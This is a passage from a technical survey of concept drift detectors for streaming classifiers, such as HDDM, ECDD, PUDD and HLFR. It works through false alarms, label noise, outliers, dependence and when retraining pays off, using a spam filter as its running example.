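$$\varepsilon_{\text{cut}} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{m}\,\sigma_W^2 \ln\frac{2n}{\delta}} + \frac{2}{3m}\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}.$$

At an error rate of 20%, the errors have a variance of 0.16, well below the maximum of 0.25, and the formula uses this lower variance.

### HDDM-A and HDDM-W

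Frías-Blanco, Campo-Ávila and colleagues (2015), in *Online and Non-Parametric Drift Detection Methods Based on Hoeffding's Bounds*, built two detectors that assume only that the observations are independent and lie within a fixed range. *HDDM-A* compares plain averages. It raises an alarm when the newer average exceeds the older one by at least

$$\varepsilon_\alpha = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}},$$

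with $m$ as in ADWIN. This is nearly ADWIN's first formula, with $\alpha$ where ADWIN has $\delta/(4n)$. HDDM-A can afford the lower threshold because it tests one cut per observation, at the point where the average so far, plus a margin for uncertainty, was lowest. *Learning with Online Drift Detection*, a paper on a closely related method, notes that a single cut also keeps the computing time per observation constant.

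The setting is $\alpha$. The documentation of scikit-multiflow, a Python library for data streams, gives a default of 0.001 for an alarm and 0.005 for a warning. Frías-Blanco and colleagues prove that if the error rate has not risen, a test has a chance of at most $\alpha$ of raising a false alarm. If the true rise is $\varsigma$, larger than $\varepsilon_\alpha$, the chance that the test misses it is at most

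$$e^{-4m(\varsigma - \varepsilon_\alpha)^2/2}.$$

For the filter's ten-point rise, with $\alpha = 0.001$ and 10,000 stable predictions, this bound falls to 5% after about 1,050 new predictions. With 1,000 stable predictions, it falls to 5% after about 19,000 new ones. Both bounds apply to one test at a cut fixed beforehand. HDDM-A chooses its cut from the data and tests after each prediction, so $\alpha$ does not determine the ARL.

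Because HDDM-A assumes so little, its threshold for $\alpha = 0.001$ is 4.6 standard deviations of the difference when the error rate is 20%, compared with 3.1 under a normal approximation. It therefore needs more than twice as many new observations as a test based on that approximation.

*HDDM-W* uses weighted averages in which each observation counts for less as it ages. The newest observation has weight $\lambda$, the one before it $\lambda(1-\lambda)$, and so on. In the formula for the threshold, the sum of the squared weights replaces $1/m$, and for a long series it approaches $\lambda/(2-\lambda)$ for each average. With scikit-multiflow's default of $\lambda = 0.05$, a weighted average is as noisy as a plain average of 39 observations. If both averages have long histories, they must then differ by 42 percentage points to set off an alarm at $\alpha = 0.001$. HDDM-W would miss the filter's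 ten-point rise unless the filter's owner cut $\lambda$ to below 0.003.

The table shows how a stable period affects four of these detectors. It gives the number of predictions each takes to detect a rise in the error rate from 20% to 30%, again assuming that errors come at exactly the expected rate. DDM has its usual limit of three standard deviations, Page–Hinkley has $a = 0.05$ and $h = 9.75$, ADWIN has $\delta = 0.05$ with the variance formula, and HDDM-A has $\alpha = 0.001$.

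| Stable predictions before the drift | DDM | Page–Hinkley | ADWIN | HDDM-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 360 | 250 | 1,400 | 530 |
| 10,000 | 880 | 200 | 620 | 360 |
| 100,000 | 2,600 | 195 | 680 | 350 |

The table can't be used to rank the detectors, because their false alarm rates differ and the Page–Hinkley settings suit this particular rise. Page–Hinkley's 195 is also above the exact average of 162, because the calculation ignores random variation. A long history helps every detector in the table except DDM. ADWIN and HDDM-A compare the new data with the old instead of pooling them, so more old data gives them a better estimate of the normal rate. ADWIN's delay grows slightly for the longest histories because a longer window has more possible cuts, and ADWIN must guard against a false alarm at each. Once ADWIN detects the drift, it drops the old data, which then no longer affects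 its response to the next drift.

### ECDD

Ross, Adams and colleagues (2012), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift*, criticize detectors with no known false alarm rate, because users can't tell whether the alarms are likely to be real. Suppose a detector raises five alarms in 500 observations. All five may be false if it gives a false alarm every 100 observations on average, but most are probably real if it gives one every 5,000.

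Their detector, *ECDD*, keeps two estimates of the error rate. The plain average $\hat{p}_t$ covers the whole stream and stands for the old rate. The weighted average

$$Z_t = (1-\lambda)Z_{t-1} + \lambda x_t$$

follows the current rate. ECDD raises an alarm when

$$Z_t > \hat{p}_t + L_t\,\sigma_{Z_t}, \qquad \sigma_{Z_t} = \sqrt{\hat{p}_t(1-\hat{p}_t)\,\frac{\lambda}{2-\lambda}\left(1-(1-\lambda)^{2t}\right)}.$$

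The user sets the ARL, and ECDD chooses $L_t$ to match it. The right $L$ for a given ARL depends on the error rate, so Ross and colleagues simulated many combinations in advance and fitted a polynomial to the results. During the stream, ECDD computes $L_t$ by putting the current $\hat{p}_t$ into the polynomial. This takes almost no time and works for any two-class classifier.

The two rival detectors in their tests had no such control. With the same settings, one of them, the paired classifier, had an ARL of 600 on one artificial stream and 285 on another. ECDD's control depends on a good estimate of the old error rate, which it lacks early in a stream. It also depends on correct polynomials, and the printed ones need checking. With $\lambda = 0.2$ and an error rate of 20%, they give $L = 2.95$ for an ARL of 400 but 2.54 for an ARL of 1,000. A longer ARL requires a higher limit, so at least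 one of the two polynomials must be wrong.

With $L = 2.95$, the filter raises an alarm when $Z_t$ passes 59%, about twice the error rate after the drift, so only a burst of errors triggers it. Four errors in a row are enough. The chance that a given four consecutive predictions are all wrong is 0.16% before the drift and 0.81% after it.

Ross and colleagues measured how the choice of ARL affects accuracy. They generated 10,000 copies each of several artificial streams in which the labels of the two classes swap halfway through. When the swap came after 50 observations, a linear classifier with ECDD got 63% of the predictions right on one stream with an ARL of 100, and 59% with an ARL of 600. When the swap came after 200, the two settings did equally well on that stream, and the longer ARL did one point better on another, 90% against 89%. The early swap left little time for false alarms,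 so the more sensitive setting did not reduce accuracy. They conclude that the false alarm rate should match how often the stream changes.

### Short memory and long memory

The length of a detector's memory affects the balance as much as its threshold does. A simple detector might average the last $w$ errors and raise an alarm when this average is three standard deviations above the filter's normal rate of 20%, which puts the limit $1.2/\sqrt{w}$ above normal. If the error rate jumps by $\Delta$, the average climbs by $\Delta/w$ with every new prediction, so the alarm comes after about $1.2\sqrt{w}/\Delta$ predictions if the window is long enough for the average to reach the limit.

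| Window $w$ | Smallest rise detected | Delay, 20% to 80% | Delay, 20% to 30% | Delay, 20% to 22% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 24 points | 10 | by chance only | by chance only |
| 225 | 8 points | 30 | 180 | by chance only |
| 900 | 4 points | 60 | 360 | by chance only |
| 3,600 | 2 points | 120 | 720 | 3,600 |

For an abrupt drift, the best window is the shortest one that can detect it, because a longer window still contains old predictions that dilute the new errors. But shorter windows give more false alarms at the same limit, because their contents turn over faster and each turnover is another chance for a random run of errors.

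The best memory length is longer for a gradual drift than for an abrupt one. If the rate climbs steadily from 20% to 30% over 1,000 predictions, the window of 900 raises its alarm about 850 predictions after the climb begins, and the window of 225 does so after about 910. When the same change was abrupt, the window of 225 was twice as fast as the window of 900. The window of 3,600 takes about 1,220 predictions to detect the gradual drift, and the window of 25 still detects nothing except by chance.

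Weighting recent data more heavily shortens a detector's memory without a sharp cutoff. With $\lambda = 0.2$, as in ECDD, an observation loses half its weight in about three steps, and the average is as noisy as a plain average of nine observations. Ross and colleagues found that changing $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.3 changed accuracy by at most two points. But the labels in those streams swapped completely, and a drift that large is easy to detect with any short memory, so the result is little evidence about small drifts.

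Frías-Blanco and colleagues recommend plain averages for abrupt drift and weighted ones for gradual drift. This is consistent with the table because HDDM-A has no fixed window. Its newer average starts at the estimated drift point, so after an abrupt drift every observation in it comes from the new concept and should get equal weight. During a gradual drift, the latest observations show the change most clearly, so it makes sense to give them more weight.

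### How drift size changes the sensitivity needed

In *Predicting Concept Drift Severity* (IJCAI 2017 Workshop), Jia, Koh and Dobbie tested how drift size affects ADWIN and a similar detector, Seed, on artificial streams of a million numbers with random noise. Seed saves time by grouping observations into blocks and considering cuts only between blocks. Both detectors found large drifts quickly and missed few of them even at low sensitivity, so extra sensitivity mostly added false alarms. Small drifts were hard to detect without high sensitivity (a high $\delta$).

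The table compares their results for $\delta = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.25$ to show how much a higher $\delta$ helps with abrupt and gradual drifts. The abrupt streams moved among ten patterns of drift frequency, and the gradual streams moved among three.

| Detector and drift | False alarms at $\delta = 0.25$, relative to 0.05 | Drifts missed | Delay in observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN, abrupt | 3.1 times | almost none at either setting | 17.8 to 17.2 |
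| Seed, abrupt | 2.1 times | almost none at either setting | 18.9 to 18.1 |
| ADWIN, gradual | 1.04 times | 8.6% to 3.8% | 56.0 to 52.4 |
| Seed, gradual | 1.4 times | 8.9% to 4.2% | 56.4 to 52.9 |

On the abrupt streams, a fivefold increase in $\delta$ doubled or tripled the false alarms and sped up detection by less than one observation. On the gradual streams, the same increase more than halved the misses. ADWIN's false alarms hardly increased there, though they were already about fifteen times as frequent as on the abrupt streams. A single value of $\delta$ therefore cannot suit a stream with both kinds of drift. Jia, Koh and Dobbie used this finding to design a detector that lowers its sensitivity when it expects large drifts.

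### PUDD: uncertainty instead of errors

A model can become less sure of its answers before it starts to get more of them wrong. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty*, built a detector, *PUDD*, to use this sign. For each observation it records

$$u = 1 - f_y(x),$$

where $f_y(x)$ is the probability that the model gave to the true label $y$. If the filter gives a spam message a 95% chance of being spam, $u$ is 0.05. If it gives 55%, the prediction is still right, but $u$ is 0.45.

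PUDD splits the recent data in two at each possible cut. It sorts the correct predictions in each part into bins by their value of $u$ and puts all the wrong predictions into one more bin. It then uses a chi-square test to check whether the two parts' counts could plausibly come from the same distribution. If the smallest $p$-value over all the cuts is below the user's threshold, PUDD raises an alarm and discards the data from before the drift.

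Lu and colleagues prove that if the bins hold the same proportions in both parts, the error rates are also equal, but the converse does not hold. PUDD's statistic therefore contains all the information in the error rate, and sometimes more. The gain can be large. Suppose that the filter is right and confident on 60% of messages, right but hesitant on 20%, and wrong on 20%, and that a drift changes these shares to 40%, 40% and 20%. The error rate is unchanged, so an error-based detector gets no evidence of the drift. The bins give a KL divergence of 0.115 per observation, four times what the errors gave when their rate rose from 20% to 30%. By the first-order formula, a detector given both sets of shares would need about 80 observations at an ARL of 10,000.

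The proof does not show that PUDD always detects drift sooner. When only the error rate changes, the extra bins add noise without adding evidence. At a $p$-value threshold of 0.001, the chi-square statistic must reach 10.8 if the test only separates correct from wrong predictions, but 20.5 if it also splits the correct ones into five bins. PUDD also needs the true labels, as error-based detectors do, because $u$ depends on them.

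PUDD's threshold controls false alarms for one cut only. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this and make no correction for testing many cuts, so the chance of a false alarm at each check tends to grow as data accumulate after the last alarm. They justify detecting drifts that leave the error rate unchanged by arguing that the chi-square test filters out inconsequential variation. But a significance test can only show that the classifier's confidence has changed, not that its errors are about to increase.

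## How can a learner tell a change from noise?

A run of errors, or a drop in confidence like the one PUDD tests for, can have causes other than drift. *Sampling variation* is chance differences between samples while the distribution stays the same. *Label noise* makes some recorded answers wrong. *Outliers* are observations from some other source, such as a faulty sensor, and they often come in short bursts. *Dependence* between successive observations makes errors cluster even when their long-run rate is constant. Each needs its own defence, and every defence adds some delay or causes some missed drifts.

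### Sampling variation

A higher threshold protects against sampling variation, but a detector that estimates its own baseline may have no threshold that both avoids false alarms and catches drifts. *What Changed?* (2026) tested detectors on ten random versions of several artificial streams, first tuning each one to avoid false alarms on streams without drift and then running it on streams with drift. DDM and its variant EDDM, which watches the distance between errors, gave false alarms at every setting tried. Page–Hinkley stopped giving them only at a threshold so high that it missed every drift in SEA, a standard artificial stream whose labelling rule changes. ADWIN missed 60% of those drifts.

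A change is harder to tell from noise in small samples. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) tested the population stability index, a widely used measure of the difference between two batches of data. With fewer than about 200 observations, the index gave false alarms on nearly all of 30 days.

### Label noise

Suppose that the spam filter's users click the wrong button on a random fraction $\nu$ of their e-mails, so that the recorded label is the opposite of the true one. A prediction then looks wrong if it is wrong and the label is right, or if it is right and the label is wrong. With a true error rate of $p$, the apparent error rate is

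$$\tilde{p} = p(1-\nu) + (1-p)\nu = \nu + (1-2\nu)p.$$

If $\nu$ is 20%, true error rates of 20% and 30% appear as 32% and 38%. The evidence per prediction falls from 0.0282 to

$$D = 0.38\ln\frac{0.38}{0.32} + 0.62\ln\frac{0.62}{0.68} = 0.0080.$$

By the first-order formula $\ln(g)/D$, the delay at an ARL of 10,000 rises from about 327 predictions to about 1,150, because each prediction provides less evidence. Most of this loss of evidence occurs because the gap between the two rates shrinks from ten points to six. Since $D$ is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, the smaller gap alone would leave 36% of the evidence per prediction. The noisy errors also vary more, which lowers this to 28%.

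| Labels flipped | Apparent error rate, before and after | $D$ | First-order delay at an ARL of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20%, 30% | 0.0282 | 327 |
| 10% | 26%, 34% | 0.0157 | 590 |
| 20% | 32%, 38% | 0.0080 | 1,150 |
| 30% | 38%, 42% | 0.0034 | 2,750 |
| 40% | 44%, 46% | 0.0008 | 11,400 |

The first-order figures are again too high at this ARL. By the random-walk approximation, flipping 20% of the labels raises the delay from about 163 predictions to about 430, still more than two and a half times as long.

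Steady label noise makes drifts harder to detect, but it does not by itself cause false alarms if the detector learns its normal error rate from equally noisy labels. Only cleaner labels can recover the lost evidence, because the lower bound on delay applies to every detector that sees only the noisy errors, whatever its threshold.

### Outliers and persistence

Suppose the filter's owner also monitors message length, and a message arrives that is a hundred times longer than usual. It may be an outlier or the first of a new kind of message. If outliers can look just like messages of the new kind, this one is equally probable under either explanation, so no rule that uses it alone can tell which it is. An outlier should be followed by ordinary messages and a change by more long ones. The main evidence of a change is therefore that the long messages continue, and waiting for that evidence delays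 detection.

A calculation shows how long the wait must be. Suppose that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the observations are outliers even when nothing has changed, and that their distribution might be the same as $f_1$, the distribution after the drift. The old concept then produces a value $x$ with probability $(1-\varepsilon)f_0(x) + \varepsilon f_1(x)$, and the likelihood ratio in favour of a change is

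$$\frac{f_1(x)}{(1-\varepsilon)f_0(x) + \varepsilon f_1(x)} < \frac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of observations are outliers, a CUSUM that allows for them adds at most $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ to its score for each observation. With one outlier in fifty, the limit is 3.9, so a CUSUM with its threshold at $\ln 10{,}000 = 9.21$ needs at least three observations to raise an alarm, however extreme they are. A CUSUM that doesn't allow for outliers has no such limit. If it is designed to detect a rise of one standard deviation in the mean of normally distributed data, a single value ten standard deviations above the old mean adds 9.5 to the score and sets off the alarm.

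A detector must wait longer when noise comes in bursts. If a faulty sensor can send up to fifty bad readings in a row, a detector must wait for more than fifty strange readings to avoid mistaking a fault for a change. It will then also miss any real change that lasts fifty readings or fewer. Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) point out in *The Window Dilemma* that the chance of detecting a concept depends on how long it lasts and how many observations it supplies, and that a concept with too few observations, a case known as *blip drift*, may be impossible to detect.

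#### Clipped and robust statistics

*Robust* methods limit the influence of any one observation. *Changepoint Detection in the Presence of Outliers* (Fearnhead and Rigaill, 2016) considers methods that divide a series into segments and fit a level to each, minimizing the total loss, which measures misfit, plus a penalty $\beta$ for every change of level. If the loss grows with the square of an observation's distance from the level, an extreme outlier can add more loss than the penalties for putting it in its own segment, and the method reports a change that never happened. Fearnhead and Rigaill prove that only a *bounded* loss, one that stops growing beyond some distance, withstands arbitrarily extreme outliers. If the loss is capped at $K$, starting a new segment at the end of the series reduces the loss by at most $K$ per observation, so the segment must contain more than $\beta/K$ observations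 to justify the penalty. By choosing $\beta$ and $K$, the user sets in advance how long a change must persist before the method can report it.

Prediction errors are already bounded, since each is 0 or 1, but a burst of them can still cause a false alarm. The whole-point CUSUM adds 3 points for an error and subtracts 1 for a correct prediction, so thirteen errors in a row add 39 points, enough to set off an alarm if the limit is 39. To guard against this, the filter's owner could group the predictions in tens and cap each group's score at 10 points, which is the score for five errors. A burst of thirteen errors falls in at most three groups, so by itself it adds no more than 30 points. When the error rate rises to 30%, the cap lowers the average climb per group from 2.0 points to 1.76, so detecting the change takes roughly 14% longer at the same limit.

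Other methods give suspicious observations less weight instead of capping them. *Sequential change point test in the presence of outliers* (2020) shows that a robust estimate of the old distribution is not enough, because outliers also enter the detector through the new observations, so its test reduces their weight there too. Altamirano, Briol and Knoblauch (2023), in *Robust and Scalable Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, apply a similar weighting to a popular Bayesian method that keeps updating the probabilities of how long ago the last change occurred. The standard version is not robust to outliers, but they prove that their weighted version is. Most robust methods, however, analyse a complete series after the fact, and *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (2026) describes the online problem as comparatively little explored.

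### Dependence between observations

Suppose the filter's errors cluster, so that the chance of an error is 50% after another error and 12.5% after a correct prediction. The long-run error rate is still 20%, but the whole-point CUSUM with its alarm at 39 points gives a false alarm after about 840 predictions on average, compared with 9,800 when errors are independent. Raising the limit to 75 points brings the average back to about 9,800. However, the delay in detecting a rise to 30% then grows from 162 predictions to about 310, if the errors stay clustered to the same degree.

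Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, give a general formula for weighted averages. If the weight of each observation shrinks by a factor $\gamma$ at every step, and $\rho_d$ is the correlation between observations $d$ steps apart, dependence multiplies the variance of the average by

$$\kappa = 1 + 2\sum_{d \geq 1}\gamma^d\rho_d.$$

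With $\gamma = 0.98$ and independent observations, the average is as noisy as a plain average of 99 observations. Prati and de Faria measured $\kappa$ for the errors of a fixed classifier on two real streams. On Airlines, which records whether flights were delayed, it was 1.04, so dependence hardly mattered. On Elec2, the New South Wales electricity data, it was 8.8, so the average is as noisy as a plain average of 11 independent observations, and a limit set at three standard deviations by assuming independence is actually at about one.

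Estimating $\kappa$ from only the correlation between neighbouring observations is unreliable, because real correlations fade slowly. For one of the series that Prati and de Faria monitored on Elec2, a formula that used only this correlation gave $\kappa = 5.3$, while the full sum gave 20.8.

#### Thresholds from shuffled data

A common way to set a detector's threshold is to shuffle the data, which removes any drift, and choose a value that gives few false alarms on the shuffled stream. But shuffling also removes the dependence between successive examples. To test this method, Prati and de Faria trained a classifier on the start of each stream, froze it, and monitored its accuracy on each of the two classes. They set the detector's threshold to give a false alarm in 5% of the shuffled runs. When they restored the original order without adding any drift, the detector raised alarms in 68%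 to 99% of the runs.

To find out how much of this came from dependence, they divided the detector's statistics by $\sqrt{\kappa}$ and kept the threshold the same. They also created a drift by scrambling the classifier's most important inputs and measured how often the detector found it.

| | Elec2 | Airlines |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms without added drift, uncorrected | 99% | 73–78% |
| Alarms without added drift, corrected | 22–25% | about half |
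| Added drifts detected, uncorrected | 91–97% | 91–95% |
| Added drifts detected, corrected | 9–29% | 60–81% |

Dependence therefore explains only some of the alarms. Prati and de Faria attribute the rest to drift, which is plausible because electricity prices vary with the seasons and the market rules changed. If they are right, many of the alarms counted as false were correct.

The experiment does not show exactly how many. Slow drift also makes distant observations resemble one another, so a measured $\kappa$ includes some of the drift that the detector is supposed to find. Prati and de Faria subtracted a moving average of about a thousand observations to remove the slowest changes before computing $\kappa$. Without this step, both the alarms and the detections fell almost to zero. When they estimated $\kappa$ from a warm-up period of only 600 observations, which is closer to what a working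 detector could do, the estimate missed the long-range correlations and the alarm rate stayed between 56% and 74%.

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) describes a drift detector that raised alarms on 29 of 45 portions of data from a system with no faults. The data had still changed. The detector's reference data came from a single level of demand, and 30 of the 45 portions came from periods when demand was different. Counting all 29 alarms as false would give a false alarm rate of 64% but ignore this change. On most real streams, the dates of the true drifts are unknown, so nobody can settle whether such alarms are false.

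#### Modelling the dependence

A detector that models the normal dependence in the data can allow for it without losing as much sensitivity. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (Mahmood, Salehi and colleagues, 2026) predicts the interference on a radio link, which comes in spells because each interfering device transmits for several time slots in a row. The method sorts the interference into levels and learns from training data how often each level follows each other level. A CUSUM then compares the new sequence of levels with these transition probabilities. A long spell of high interference adds little to its running total if such spells were normal in training, but a change in how spells begin and end adds a lot.

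The predictor redraws its levels only after the detector confirms a change, because constant redrawing would itself alter the sequence that the detector watches. In simulations with five kinds of drift, the method used 5.7% to 13.2% less of the radio channel than a predictor that refitted itself on all past data with fixed levels, while its reliability stayed within about a percentage point. In simulations without drift, channel use changed by less than 0.5%. The method needs training data that represent normal behaviour well and a model that captures how the observations depend on one another.

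### Warning zones and confirming tests

A warning level like DDM's gives the new model recent data to start from, but it does not make alarms rarer, because an alarm still depends on the higher threshold. Storing that data takes some memory, and a warning that comes too early mixes old data into the new model. Wang and Abraham (2015), in *Concept Drift Detection for Streaming Data*, use the same scheme in their Linear Four Rates (LFR) detector.

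A learner can reduce false alarms by running a second test after each alarm. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptation with Hierarchical Hypothesis Testing* (Yu, Abraham and colleagues, 2017) describes HLFR, a detector that adds a second test to another detector, LFR. LFR tracks four rates, including the share of positive cases that the model finds and the share of its positive predictions that are right. This makes LFR sensitive but also prone to false alarms, so HLFR uses the second test to check each LFR alarm.

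1. It takes a segment of $W$ observations from before the alarm and another of the same length from after it.
2. It trains a classifier on the earlier segment and measures its error on the later one.
3. It pools the two segments, splits the pool at random into two halves, trains on one half and tests on the other, and does this 1,000 times.
4. It confirms the drift only if the error in the original order is among the largest 5% or so.

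If nothing has changed, the order of the observations makes no difference and the original error should look like the others. Let $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ be the false alarm probabilities of the two tests, and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ their probabilities of missing a drift. If the tests are independent, the combination has

$$\alpha = \alpha_1\alpha_2, \qquad \beta = \beta_1 + (1-\beta_1)\beta_2.$$

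When a second test checks each alarm from the first, with false alarm probabilities of 1% for the first test and 5% for the second, and a 10% chance of a miss in each, the combined false alarm probability falls to 0.05% and the miss probability rises to 19%. The second test can only reject alarms, so it cannot recover a drift that the first one missed.

Yu and colleagues ran HLFR and five other detectors 100 times on each of four streams. HLFR's alarms were more often correct than LFR's, and it found about as many drifts as LFR on three streams and fewer on the fourth. On a collection of 9,324 real e-mails, HLFR avoided some of LFR's apparent false alarms but missed a likely drift near the 1,800th message that the other detectors found. The average delays were almost the same, at 482 observations for HLFR and 458 for LFR on SEA. But HLFR records a confirmed drift as starting at the first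 alarm, so these figures appear to leave out the wait for the $W$ later observations that the second test needs. HLFR must train about 1,000 classifiers for every alarm.

#### A test on noisy labels

Wang (2024), in *Concept drift detection using machine learning in data stream*, designed a two-step detector for noisy data called *NTDDM*. It first tracks the model's precision, the share of its positive predictions that are right, and flags a potential drift when precision falls well below its best level. It then collects more data, takes a random half of the precision values from before and after the flag, and uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether the two samples come from the same distribution. It confirms a drift only if the $p$-value is below 0.001.

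Wang compared NTDDM with six other detectors on 16 artificial streams of 1,000 observations, each with a drift at observation 500. A run counted as a success if the detector raised at least one alarm in the 200 observations after the drift and no more than three alarms in total. Over 100 runs of each stream, NTDDM had or tied for the highest success rate on 13 of the 16 streams.

| Labels flipped in SEA | NTDDM | DDM | EDDM | HDDM-W | ADWIN |
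|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85% | 75% | 85% | 67% | 10% |
| 10% | 74% | 25% | 32% | 54% | 1% |
| 20% | 49% | 6% | 28% | 30% | 0% |

NTDDM lost less than DDM, but at 20% noise it still failed in half the runs. Confirmation can filter out false alarms but cannot recover evidence lost to noise. The comparison also favors NTDDM to an unknown degree, because the other detectors mostly ran at their library's recommended settings instead of at a common false alarm rate. In addition, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test assumes independent values, but each precision value shares nearly all its data with the one before. Taking a random half of the values reduces this dependence but does not remove it.

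### Agreement among detectors

Running several detectors side by side can make either false alarms or misses rarer, depending on how many must agree. Suppose three independent detectors each have a 1% chance of a false alarm in some period and a 10% chance of missing a drift.

| Rule for raising the alarm | False alarm | Miss |
|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 1% | 10% |
| Any of the three | 3.0% | 0.1% |
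| At least two of the three | 0.03% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 27% |

The two-out-of-three rule improves on a single detector in both respects, but only because the detectors are independent. Detectors that monitor the same model's errors are not independent, since a chance run of errors tends to set them all off together. In the extreme case, three copies of the same detector are no better than one. Yu and colleagues cite an experimental survey in which ensembles of detectors did no better than single ones. They add that most ensembles raise an alarm when any member does, which is the wrong rule for sensitive detectors that already give too many false alarms.

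Agreement also costs time, since a rule that needs two alarms must wait for the second-fastest detector.

### When the noise itself increases

A learner can tell drift from a passing disturbance by whether it lasts, but some noise is permanent. Suppose the mail program moves its spam button, and from then on users mislabel 20% of their messages at random. The filter's true error rate is still 20%, but its apparent error rate jumps to 32%. The whole-point CUSUM with its alarm at 39 points goes off after about 124 predictions on average, sooner than the 162 it needs for a true rise to 30%.

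By the usual definition this is real drift, because the recorded labels now depend on the messages in a different way, so the alarm is not false. HLFR's confirming test would also detect it. A classifier trained on clean labels would have an apparent error of about 32% on the noisy ones, compared with an average of about 26% for the random splits, which mix clean and noisy labels.

Yet retraining cannot repair the damage. As long as users flip fewer than half the labels at random, the most probable label for each message is the same as before, so the best rule has not changed. A new model would have to learn that rule again from fewer and worse examples. A reset can still help by giving the detector a new baseline of 32%, so that it stops raising alarms about the noise.

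The error rate alone cannot distinguish a rise in noise from a change in what counts as spam. A learner can tell them apart by training a second model on recent data and comparing it with the old one. The new model should make fewer errors on the latest messages if what counts as spam has changed, but not if only the noise has increased. The comparison needs enough new labels to train a competent second model, and noisy labels increase the number needed.

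### Data altered on purpose

Analyses of random noise do not cover deliberate corruption, in which an attacker chooses which observations to alter, and when, to imitate a lasting change or hide a real one. *Adversarially robust change point detection* (2021) studies an attacker who can corrupt a limited fraction of the data and change the form of the corruption at every step. Even if that fraction is constant, the smallest achievable error in dating a change is of the same order as with clean data. If the attacker can also place outliers in clusters, a larger error is unavoidable.

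Requiring several sensors to agree offers some protection against tampering. Xie and colleagues describe attacks in which an adversary alters a sensor's readings to delay an alarm or provoke a false one. An adversary who controls only one sensor cannot raise an alarm alone if the rule waits for two sensors' CUSUMs to cross the threshold. The spam filter has no such protection, because all its detectors use the same labels, and a spammer with many accounts can report wanted mail as spam.

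## Which genuine changes do not call for retraining?

An alarm can be correct and still be a poor reason to retrain, because the change in the data may leave the model as accurate as before, do less harm than a reset would, or even make the model's task easier.

### Changes that a learner can leave alone

Suppose the spam filter's users sign up for more newsletters, which the filter already sorts well. This is virtual drift in a region the model handles, so a new model would have to learn the same rule again. *What Changed?* tested retraining on an artificial stream in which only the inputs changed. Retraining used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy only from 89.4% to 89.6%. On SEA, where the drift is real, it raised accuracy from 86.7% to 91.7%. Error-based detectors raised alarms on the first stream too, even at settings that gave no false alarms on streams without drift.

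Whether virtual drift calls for a new model also depends on the kind of model. Suppose a spam filter can judge messages only by their sender, and a shop sends both receipts, which its customers want, and advertisements, which they regard as spam. While most of the messages are receipts, the filter's best rule is to let all the shop's mail through. If advertisements become the majority, the best rule is to block it all, even though no message has changed its label. A filter that also uses the text can label both kinds correctly, whatever the mixture. In *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss*, Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022) prove more generally that virtual drift alone never forces a change of model for decision trees or nearest-neighbour methods, but can for linear regression and support vector machines. The result concerns the best model each method could learn, so a flexible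 model still needs enough old data from the regions that become more common.

A second kind of change is too small to repay a reset. If the filter's error rate rises from 20% to 20.5%, it makes five more errors per 1,000 predictions. Suppose that a new model would eventually bring the rate back to 20%, but that it gets 22% of its first 4,000 predictions wrong because it has few examples to learn from. It then makes 60 more errors than the old model would have made, and it needs another 12,000 predictions to make up for them. If the next drift comes sooner, the reset has added errors. (The next section deals with the costs of needless retraining.)

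Some changes even reduce the error rate. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) gives an example with two overlapping classes, the rarer of which initially makes up 25% of the data. By the paper's formula, the classifier gets 33% of the rarer class and 6% of the other class wrong, for an overall error rate of 12.7%. If the rarer class's share falls to 10%, the error rate falls to 8.7%, and if its share rises to 75%, the error rate rises to 26%. Both changes are real drift because they alter the probability that a given point belongs to that class. After the fall to 10%, even perfect retraining would lower the error rate by only 1.7 points, to 7.0%.

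### A test for harm

Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore test whether the model has become worse by more than its owner will tolerate. The owner chooses a loss with a fixed maximum, such as 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The *risk* of the model $f$ is its expected loss, which in this case is its error rate. Let $R_S(f)$ be the risk on the old data, $R_T(f)$ the risk on the new data, and $\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$ the largest acceptable rise. The test decides between

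$$H_0: R_T(f) \leq R_S(f) + \varepsilon_{\text{tol}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad H_1: R_T(f) > R_S(f) + \varepsilon_{\text{tol}}.$$

Under the null hypothesis $H_0$, the distribution may change in any way as long as the risk stays within the tolerance. Since we don't know either risk exactly, the test uses a bound on each.

1. Before deployment, measure the loss on labelled data that the model has not trained on. Compute an upper bound $\hat{U}_S$ that lies below $R_S(f)$ with probability at most $\delta_S$.
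2. After each new labelled observation, compute a lower bound $\hat{L}_T^{(t)}$ on $R_T(f)$.
3. Raise an alarm as soon as $\hat{L}_T^{(t)} > \hat{U}_S + \varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$.

If no harmful change occurs, the probability that the test ever raises an alarm is at most $\delta_S + \delta_T$, where $\delta_T$ is the probability that the lower bound is ever too high. This guarantee needs a *confidence sequence*, a series of bounds that are all correct at once with the stated probability. An ordinary confidence bound is reliable for one look at the data, but the chance of an error grows if the owner looks after every observation. In simulations by Podkopaev and Ramdas at a level of 10%, the false alarm rate under continuous monitoring soon exceeded 10% with the ordinary bound but not with the confidence sequence.

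The test is cautious because the old risk is uncertain. With 1,000 held-out observations, the upper bound on that risk is about 2.5 points above the measured error rate. In the two-class example, with a tolerance of five points, an error rate above 17.7% counts as harmful, but the alarm goes off only when the lower bound on the current error rate passes about 20.2%. An error rate of 19% would therefore be harmful but usually go unreported, however long it lasted. More held-out data would narrow this gap.

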